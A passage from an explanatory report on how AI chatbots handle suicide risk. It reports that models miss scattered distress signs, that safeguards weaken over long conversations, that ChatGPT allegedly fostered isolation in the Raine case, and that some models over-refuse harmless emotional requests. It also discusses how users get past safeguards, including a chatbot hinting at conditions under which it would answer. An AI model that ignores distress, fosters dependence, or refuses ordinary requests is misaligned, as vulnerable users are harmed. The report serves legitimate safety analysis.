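The figures of 3–6% understate how often the chatbots recognized distress. In eight of the nine scenarios, the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion to seek support, so a chatbot that noticed the distress but responded mildly still failed. GPT-5.5 usually suggested support even when the signs were spread out. But it put the user's safety ahead of the task in only one of 270 of those conversations, compared with 31% when the signs appeared together. Grok 4.3 missed much more, and ignored the distress completely in 57% of conversations where the signs were spread out.

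The 5% block rate in the mathematical model therefore probably underestimates how often most of these chatbots detect at least one of the signs. But a mild suggestion in reply to the last message doesn't prove that the chatbot had combined all five signs, since it might have been responding only to the last one.

The test may be too harsh in one respect, because it grades only the reply to the 21st message. A chatbot that had urged the user to see a doctor five messages earlier, and didn't repeat the advice, would score badly. The researchers also tested the models directly instead of through the companies' apps, which add hidden instructions, classifiers and memory that could change the replies. The grading model was a version of Claude, which might be biased toward other versions. But one of the researchers graded 80 replies separately and agreed closely with it, so bias seems unlikely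 to explain the gap between 6% and 59%.

Peart and colleagues describe a study that found the same weakness. Liu and colleagues gave three chatbots the same messages about suicide risk, and the chatbots intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the messages came as one prompt, but in only 50% when they came as a five-turn conversation. The single prompt also told the chatbot to consider all the earlier statements, which probably helped.

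The companies' guidelines may explain some of the difference between models. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should share information that a user would want even if they haven't asked for it. At the time of the test, OpenAI's guidelines prohibited the model from ever overriding what the user had asked for. A user who asks for a recipe and mentions having no appetite has asked only for the recipe. Peart and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the guidelines cause the difference.

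Trained people miss signs of suicide risk too. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A safeguard that depends on recognizing danger will therefore miss some users however well a company builds it.

A chatbot that misses a user's distress is less likely to refuse a dangerous request, because many requests are dangerous only in context. In one test that Peart and colleagues describe, a user mentions a serious setback and then asks a factual question that would otherwise be harmless. Across all the cases in that test, models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for human therapists.

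### Children who mention abuse in passing

Safeguards do not check for some kinds of danger. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, examined 174 categories of harm from 17 systems that companies and researchers use to filter or test chatbots. Of the 144 definitions they could sort, 104 describe something the chatbot might say, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reveals that another person is hurting them. Several systems do include child abuse, but as content that a chatbot must not produce.

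Egal and Taskin then wrote five messages in the style of children who hint at harm and sent them to six chatbots. All six recognized the harm and refused when the child said that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret, but none did when the child mentioned being hurt at home while asking for homework help. None of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

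This is a small test, with one attempt for each message and chatbot. But Egal and Taskin used the companies' consumer chatbots, so their results can't be explained by missing instructions and classifiers, as those of the other test might be. The child asking for homework help makes no harmful request, so the chatbot has nothing to refuse. Better detection alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the filters they examined respond to danger by blocking or refusing, and a child who has just hinted at abuse needs someone to ask what happened.

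### Safeguards that weaken during a conversation

On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT refers a user to a hotline when they first mention suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. That user may have just kept talking, without pressing for the answer.

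Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements, some of them expressing suicidal thoughts, into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. The later a suicidal statement came, the less reliably models flagged it.

In September 2025, after its admission, OpenAI said it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and follow its safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The next month, it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress more reliably. In February 2026, it announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

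Since May 2026, ChatGPT has carried safety summaries from one chat to the next. These seem to have little downside for most people, because users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. But OpenAI still calls recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

The German news site heise online reported in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions* that OpenAI expected the updated models to be 95% reliable in longer conversations. This could mean that one in 20 long conversations goes wrong. It could also mean that one in 20 replies is bad, in which case a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply, assuming mistakes occur independently. Separate failure rates for the tenth, hundredth and thousandth message would be more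 informative, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published them.

An alert to a parent could still protect a teenager after the chatbot's own safeguards have weakened, but testers found that alerts can fail even when the danger is explicit.

### When a user turns down help

A safeguard can also lapse after a single reply. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Subigya Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies. Their scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined crisis referrals up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

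All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the chatbot's first reply, so chatbots are very good at offering help when a user states the danger outright. They differed widely in how they responded when the user declined. The average number of times a user could decline outside help while the chatbot kept recommending it ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible ten, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the referral after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations.

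Many chatbots stop suggesting a helpline once a user says "no thanks", even though that user isn't trying to evade the safeguard. Nepal and colleagues also note that people with more severe symptoms tend to be least willing to seek help. If so, a chatbot that accepts the first "no" may drop the referral most often for the people who most need it.

A chatbot that stops referring a user to outside help may still ask about their safety. In one conversation, the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it. It stopped recommending outside help but asked whether the user was safe, as the Claude models did in nearly every reply at that stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both kept repeating their referrals, but after the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

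Claude Opus 5 also responded best of the six models to scattered signs of distress. A company that published only one of these two tests could make the same model look very safe or very unsafe.

The count may understate how persistent some chatbots are, because it stopped at the first reply without a referral even if the chatbot would have repeated the referral in its next message. In about 54% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help again after the user changed the subject. This was far more common when the user had expressed an intention to act than when they had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

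Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots and found that every newer version persisted less. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. This could be a step backward or an improvement, because nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Repeating the same helpline number may lead some people to stop reading it, though someone who turned it down out of embarrassment may accept it the third time.

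The researchers suggest borrowing from courses that train the public to help someone in a suicidal crisis. These courses teach people to find out what is stopping the person from getting help. For example, someone might refuse to call a helpline because they fear that the police will come, and repeating the number doesn't address that fear. Chatbots asked about such obstacles in only 2% of the replies that urged outside help. No experiment has yet shown whether asking would lead more people to accept help.

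Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This may comfort someone briefly, but it leaves them relying on the chatbot alone. The scripted user never asked for harmful information, so the study doesn't show whether chatbots drop refusals as easily as referrals.

### The dispute over circumvention in the Raine case

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company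 put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

In its response, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal (2025). The company also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use, which forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".

OpenAI and the teen's parents seem to agree that he got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, his parents say so in their own lawsuit. The two sides dispute who is responsible for it.

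If OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in about nine months is right, it suggests that ChatGPT often detected that he was in danger. But a referral can appear in the same reply as a harmful answer, and the count doesn't show how many harmful answers ChatGPT gave or withheld. It also doesn't show what ChatGPT did after he turned down a referral, which is where Nepal and colleagues found the largest differences between chatbots.

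According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the filing also says that Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. Another suggestion to talk to somebody may be of little help to someone who has already tried that.

No court seems to have decided yet which side is right. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, which supported the move. The Raines opposed it. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all 12 cases until the courts assigned a judge to manage them together. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from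 the same day, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The Raines' case depends heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. They argue that it is a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. If the family's test applies, the court may have to consider what customers expect of a safeguard when a distressed teenager pushes against it, and a parent might reasonably expect it to keep working.

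Circumvention does not explain some of the other claims. In the newest case, a Lebanese family alleges that their 15-year-old son told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family also alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. If these allegations are true, the problem was ChatGPT's behavior when no one had circumvented a safeguard.

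### Who counts as a non-adversarial user

People can get past a safeguard without having set out to do so, especially if the chatbot shows them how. So even if Raine defeated OpenAI's safeguards, as the company argues, he may not have been an adversarial user. Suppose a chatbot declines a request but adds that it could answer under certain conditions, which it has no way to check. It has then told the user what to claim, and a user who lies about meeting those conditions hasn't had to work out how to get past the safeguard.

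The chat transcripts should show whether anything like this happened in Raine's case. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company gave them to the court under seal because the original complaint quoted only selected parts that needed more context. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. OpenAI's description of Raine is more accurate if he already knew a way round the safeguards than if ChatGPT suggested one, in which case the company would be blaming a 16-year-old for following its own product's advice.

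Users who intend to get an answer that a safeguard blocks usually have to make an effort, but when the chatbot itself suggests a way around the safeguard, they may make almost none. Whether friction works depends on that effort, even though intention matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame.

In the mathematical model's main example, about 16% of users got the harmful response. If a suggestion from the chatbot raised the retry rate to 80% and made every retry succeed, 82% would get it. The users and their wishes would be the same, so calling them adversarial would hide the fact that the chatbot's suggestion caused the increase.

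A company's reasoning is circular if it treats everyone who gets past its safeguards as an adversary. The safeguards then protect all non-adversarial users by definition, and no death or injury could count against them. Researchers could avoid this by classifying users according to their first request. Someone who begins by asking plainly for what they want would count as non-adversarial, and anything they did after a refusal would count toward the retry rate. Someone who opened with a prepared trick would belong in a separate group.

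Companies could also test whether a chatbot suggests ways around its own refusals. A tester would send a plain request and then do only what the chatbot suggested. If this led to a harmful answer, anyone could reproduce the failure without skill, and a person in crisis could run into it by accident.

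## What friction costs the people it is meant to protect

A safeguard can hurt people in distress even when it works as intended. In the mathematical model, whether a safeguard was worthwhile depended partly on how much it harmed the people it stopped. Nobody has measured that harm, but interviews and surveys give some idea of what it involves.

### When a refusal feels like rejection

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. One user said they felt ashamed when a chatbot declined to discuss something. Another became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking about a subject, and compared it to losing a friend. A third told a chatbot that alcohol tired him more as he aged. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see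 a doctor, which left him feeling "infantilized".

The wording of refusals may make this worse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of chatbots' refusals were explicit and that only 3% gave an explanation first, as people often do when they turn somebody down. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the resulting distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that it may also raise the risk of physical harm. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not estimate how often either harm occurs.

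The survey answers are milder than those in the interviews. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Tang and colleagues took the examples from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, so a typical refusal may do less harm than these. But the users' ratings varied widely, so refusals could help some people and badly hurt others even though the average is near neutral.

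Participants also expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones (4.07 versus 3.49). The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. However, he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, and said this made the advice easier to accept.

### When a refusal ends a disclosure

Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specializes in suicide, argues in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy in someone who may have worked up the nerve to mention it for the first time. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a teenager who opens up, receives a standard helpline message and is then less willing to seek support again.

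The evidence on retries is harder to interpret because a user who stops writing after a refusal may have wanted to talk, in which case the chatbot missed a chance to help.

Human helpers face a similar problem. One psychologist told Tang and colleagues that clients often feel betrayed when she has to intervene because of their suicidal intentions, and may decide to tell her nothing more. She still thought a chatbot should refer people in crisis to professionals, because nobody can predict how a user will interpret its other replies. She can try to repair the relationship with a client afterward, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

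Her argument is a good reason to refer people to human help, but it doesn't require the chatbot to stop talking to them. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a chatbot may do harm by cutting off a conversation when it could have helped.

### When a user wanted support and not a method

A chatbot may treat a harmless request as dangerous, such as when someone who feels hopeless asks how to get through the night. *EmoRSS* (2026) tested 128 harmless emotional requests on two small open models. One deflected or refused 30 of them (23%) and the other 18 (14%). A technique for reducing refusals roughly halved both numbers but made some of the other answers less empathetic. Larger commercial chatbots may behave quite differently.

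A referral can also miss what the person needs. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot repeatedly suggested it. One reported being frustrated by the repetition and going to sleep.

Some people have reasons to avoid helplines. One user in the interviews feared that calling 988 would bring the police to the door. The service describes involving the police as a last resort, as Miers and Yeh note in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. The same user, who has a disability, found advice to take a walk outside insensitive.

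Referrals can still be useful. Only four of the 53 people in the survey were actively thinking about suicide when they turned to the chatbot, so a suicide helpline wasn't the obvious next step for most of them. The sample is also small. If 5% of such users would contact a helpline, there would still be about a 7% chance that nobody in a group of 53 did. Ajmani and colleagues also cite research showing that helplines reduce immediate risk for people who use them. Showing a helpline number does little harm if the chatbot keeps talking, but much more if the number replaces the conversation.

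### How many people say chatbots help or harm them

The British survey by the polling company Censuswide, in which 37% of adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health, also asked those users what happened when they did. The table shows their answers, as published in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

| What users reported | Share |
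|---|---|
| Found chatbots beneficial | 66% |
| Felt less alone | 27% |
| Received useful information about managing suicidal thoughts, including helplines | 21% |
| Avoided a potential mental health crisis | 20% |
| Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Had psychotic symptoms that a chatbot triggered or worsened | 11% |
| Felt more anxious or depressed | 11% |
| Had thoughts of self-harm or suicide that a chatbot triggered | 9% |

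About 740 of the 2,000 people surveyed had used a chatbot this way, so chance could move the 11% figures by about two points in either direction. The same person could report both benefit and harm. Subtracting the 11% who received harmful information from the 20% who avoided a crisis would also be a mistake, because the damage from one dangerous answer could outweigh the good from many comforting ones.

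Users can't know how they would have fared without the chatbot. Crises often pass, so some of the 20% may be crediting the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway. A chatbot that agrees with everything may also make people feel better while strengthening the beliefs that are hurting them. And the survey can't include anyone who died, so it may miss the most serious harm.

Some of the harm figures could be too high. As many people reported psychotic symptoms as reported feeling more anxious or depressed, which is surprising because psychosis is much rarer. Some respondents may have interpreted the question loosely or answered carelessly. The published results also don't cover refusals, so they can't show whether safeguards caused any of the benefits or harms.

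In Ajmani's survey, 79% of users were satisfied with the chatbot, and 60% took a constructive step afterward. They used a coping technique it had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and asked each person about their most memorable experience. The results therefore probably leave out people who had tried a chatbot once, disliked it and forgotten about it.

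Reported benefits can also coexist with poor safety, and the companion app Replika may have saved some people while endangering others. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide. But in simulated suicidal crises, Replika was one of the two companion apps that averaged about three times as many red flags as general-purpose chatbots.

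*Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* describes a survey by BACP, the British counseling association, in which 19% of therapists reported children receiving harmful mental health advice. This is not the share of children who received such advice, because a therapist who sees dozens of children could answer yes after hearing of one case.

The British charity Mind received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but nearly 10% of its safeguarding concerns in the first half of that year were about AI, according to its *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026). The increase could come from more harm, more use of AI, or staff having learned to look for the problem.

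Mind also commissioned a survey in which 60% of people who had recently used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of using formal support. Nearly one in five of that group couldn't get formal support. If a chatbot refuses to talk to people who couldn't get support and suggests a therapist, it refers them to the kind of help they were already unable to get.

### Repairing and rewriting refusals

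Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who grew more emotional during a conversation, each moving from mild confusion to blame and then to challenging the chatbot directly. They built the users' personalities from 298 existing dialogues. The chatbots generally stayed polite, but many replies became repetitive or moralizing, and failures grew more common as users became more emotional.

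The researchers argue that a chatbot should try to repair such a conversation instead of ending it. However, they designed their simulated users to excuse questionable behavior and resist responsibility, so these users poorly represent people seeking help. The study identifies where conversations go wrong but does not establish whether a repair would work.

Tang and colleagues interviewed people who had met refusals. The interviewees wanted the chatbot to blame its own limits rather than the user, to acknowledge feelings before suggesting other help, and to ask what someone meant before refusing. One professional suggested offering a choice between two crisis services, so that the user has a decision to make. Another suggested checking later whether the user had contacted anyone. These ideas are plausible but untested.

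*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites a chatbot's reply before an adolescent would see it. When software flags a reply as unsafe or as a refusal, a language model rewrites it under rules for that subject. The rules for self-harm require the model to remove any usable information about methods, then acknowledge the person's distress and encourage them to seek support.

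The researchers sent 513 prompts, mostly from child-safety tests, to four models. Of the 2,052 replies, 237 were refusals and 25 were unsafe. The system turned 177 of these 262 problem replies (68%) into replies that were neither refusals nor unsafe, including 21 of the 29 on self-harm and mental health. The success rate ranged from 34% to 96% across the four models. Two other language models rated the guidance in the problem replies at 3.65 out of 5 before rewriting and 4.09 after.

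No teenagers took part, and the prompts were single messages. The test also counts every refusal as a failure, even where a refusal might have been the best answer, and could count a vague, unhelpful reply as a success. Still, unsafe replies fell from 25 to eight after rewriting, which suggests that a company could make refusals less abrupt without releasing more dangerous material, at least in short exchanges.

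The system worked best when it changed only the problem replies. When it rewrote every reply, one model's refusal rate rose from 17% to 25%.

### Letting users explain what they meant

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe*, studied how chatbots respond to requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. They started with 398 such requests and had a language model play the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 chatbots. The simulated user explained the purpose in some conversations and only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk in others.

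For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose and measured how much of it the chatbot supplied. They also scored the most harmful reply in each conversation from 1 to 5 and treated 4 or more as harmful. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the 14 chatbots.

| Situation | Harmless information supplied | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
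| First reply, with no purpose given | 11–38% | 1.3–2.8 |
| First reply, with the purpose given at the start | 25–72% | 1.5–2.9 |
| Longer conversation without an explanation | 15–50% | 1.7–3.3 |
| Longer conversation with an explanation | 37–75% | 2.1–3.9 |

Explanations made the chatbots much more useful, but their harm scores also rose. Part of that rise may come from scoring the worst of several replies, which tends to be worse than a single reply. Chatbots that began with firm refusals ended up about as harmful as the others, so a strict first reply gave no lasting protection.

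The researchers wrote the users in this test to always be honest about their purpose. A real chatbot can't check whether a user is being honest, so it shouldn't give out information about suicide methods on the basis of a stated purpose.

A chatbot can still ask what someone meant if the answer changes only the kind of support it offers. Suppose a user writes that they can't do this anymore, and the chatbot asks what they mean. If they mean their job, it can help them plan a difficult conversation with their manager. If they mean their life, it can ask whether they are safe and stay with that subject. It has no reason to discuss suicide methods in either case.

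### Whether a chatbot can withhold a method and keep talking

A chatbot can withhold information about a method without withholding conversation. The evidence from fences, pack limits and pesticide bans supports only withholding the information, because none of those measures worked by leaving people with no one to talk to.

People who work in suicide prevention routinely make this distinction. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a widely used approach called Question, Persuade, Refer, in which an ordinary person with some training asks directly about suicide, encourages the other person to accept help and connects them to it. They also point out that telling someone to call 988 is not the same as making a safety plan, which a person writes with a helper.

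Continuing a conversation also has risks, because a safeguard can fail on each new reply and can weaken as the conversation gets longer.

Companies also have to decide how openly to withhold information. In experiments, people preferred partial answers that hid what was missing over flat refusals. But one user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed came to prefer flat refusals, because she recognized standard phrases in the softer ones, mixed into what looked like ordinary conversation, and found it harder to trust the rest. A chatbot could avoid both problems by stating plainly that it won't discuss methods and then asking what has happened.

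In short tests, the rewriting system removed dangerous details while adding support, and some Claude models kept asking scripted users about their safety after those users declined a referral. No public study seems to have tested whether a chatbot can both withhold dangerous details and keep supporting the user through hours of conversation with someone who is really in crisis.

### What California and New York require

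The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but excludes customer service bots and some other narrow products. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may include general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

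An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. The law doesn't require the conversation to stop when the notice appears.

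A reporting rule that begins in July 2027 is less clear. Each year, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer could read that phrase as a reason to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even supportively.

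The count of referrals will also be hard to interpret. It could rise because more people are in crisis, because detection improved, or because the chatbot shows the notice to more people who don't need it. The law doesn't require reporting on what users did next. Tang and colleagues worry that rules of this kind encourage the generic referrals that some of their participants found dismissive.

New York's shorter law, published by the New York State Senate as *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service. The word "address" leaves room for a supportive conversation, but a company could meet the explicit referral requirement with a standard message.

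In California, a person injured by a violation of its law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

### Whether less liability would produce better replies

Miers and Yeh argue that the threat of lawsuits makes chatbots worse at helping people. No company can prevent every suicide, so any conversation that someone later links to a death becomes a legal risk. They expect companies to push the 988 crisis line at any sign of distress or end conversations. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, because some users will harm themselves however good the system becomes. They suggest considering legal protection like Section 230, the American law that shields websites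 from liability for much of what their users post.

The opposite argument is that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. A company earns money from a chatbot that people enjoy using. If it can't be held liable for a death, the family bears nearly all of the loss, and the company has less reason to spend money or delay a product to prevent another death. Freedenthal describes OpenAI's new safety measures as a belated response to deaths and lawsuits. Bad publicity may have mattered too, but this at least fits the view that companies invest more in safety when failures cost them more money.

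The lawsuits against OpenAI create some of the pressure that Miers and Yeh describe, because families have faulted the company for failing to end dangerous conversations. But chatbots haven't consistently pushed crisis services harder. After OpenAI launched its teen version, replies named a hotline less often when the prompt called for a crisis resource. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* found that newer chatbots also gave up sooner when users declined a referral. Both changes happened as lawsuits accumulated, which is evidence against a simple link between liability and blunt referrals.

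Kaveladze and colleagues propose a compromise. A company would receive legal protection only if it could show that its chatbot followed agreed guidelines for crisis support, and it would have to cooperate with independent audits. Under the guidelines, the chatbot would find out how serious the danger is, stay supportive during a referral and help the user choose a realistic next step.

This is better than unconditional protection because a company would have to earn it. But if the auditors checked only whether a helpline number appeared, companies would have little reason to improve anything else. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and could benefit from such protection. One of them, Jina Suh, also helped write the two studies of users by Tang and Ajmani, so the three papers aren't fully independent support for the same view.

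### Whether calling it friction excuses a weak safeguard

After any failure, a company could use the friction argument as an excuse and say it never expected the safeguard to stop everyone. But the argument is that an imperfect safeguard is better than none, which is a reason to keep the safeguard but not to leave it unimproved. A company that relies on this defense should at least publish its block rate for ordinary users.

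False reassurance is a harder problem, because a safeguard can make other people less careful. Suppose that attentive parents would keep harmful material from 40% of teenagers in some dangerous situation (an invented figure). The safeguard in the mathematical model's main example protects 59%. If the two work independently, they protect about 75% together. If parents trust the safeguard so much that they stop paying attention, protection falls to 59%, which is still better than attentive parents alone.

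By contrast, a safeguard that misses most signs of distress, with a block rate of 5%, protects about 3% of users in the same model. If parents relax because of it, protection falls from 40% to 3%, and the teenagers would have been safer if the company had offered no safeguard and told their parents there was none.

Clear information about a safeguard's limits would reduce this danger. California's law requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but it doesn't make them reveal how often their safeguards fail.
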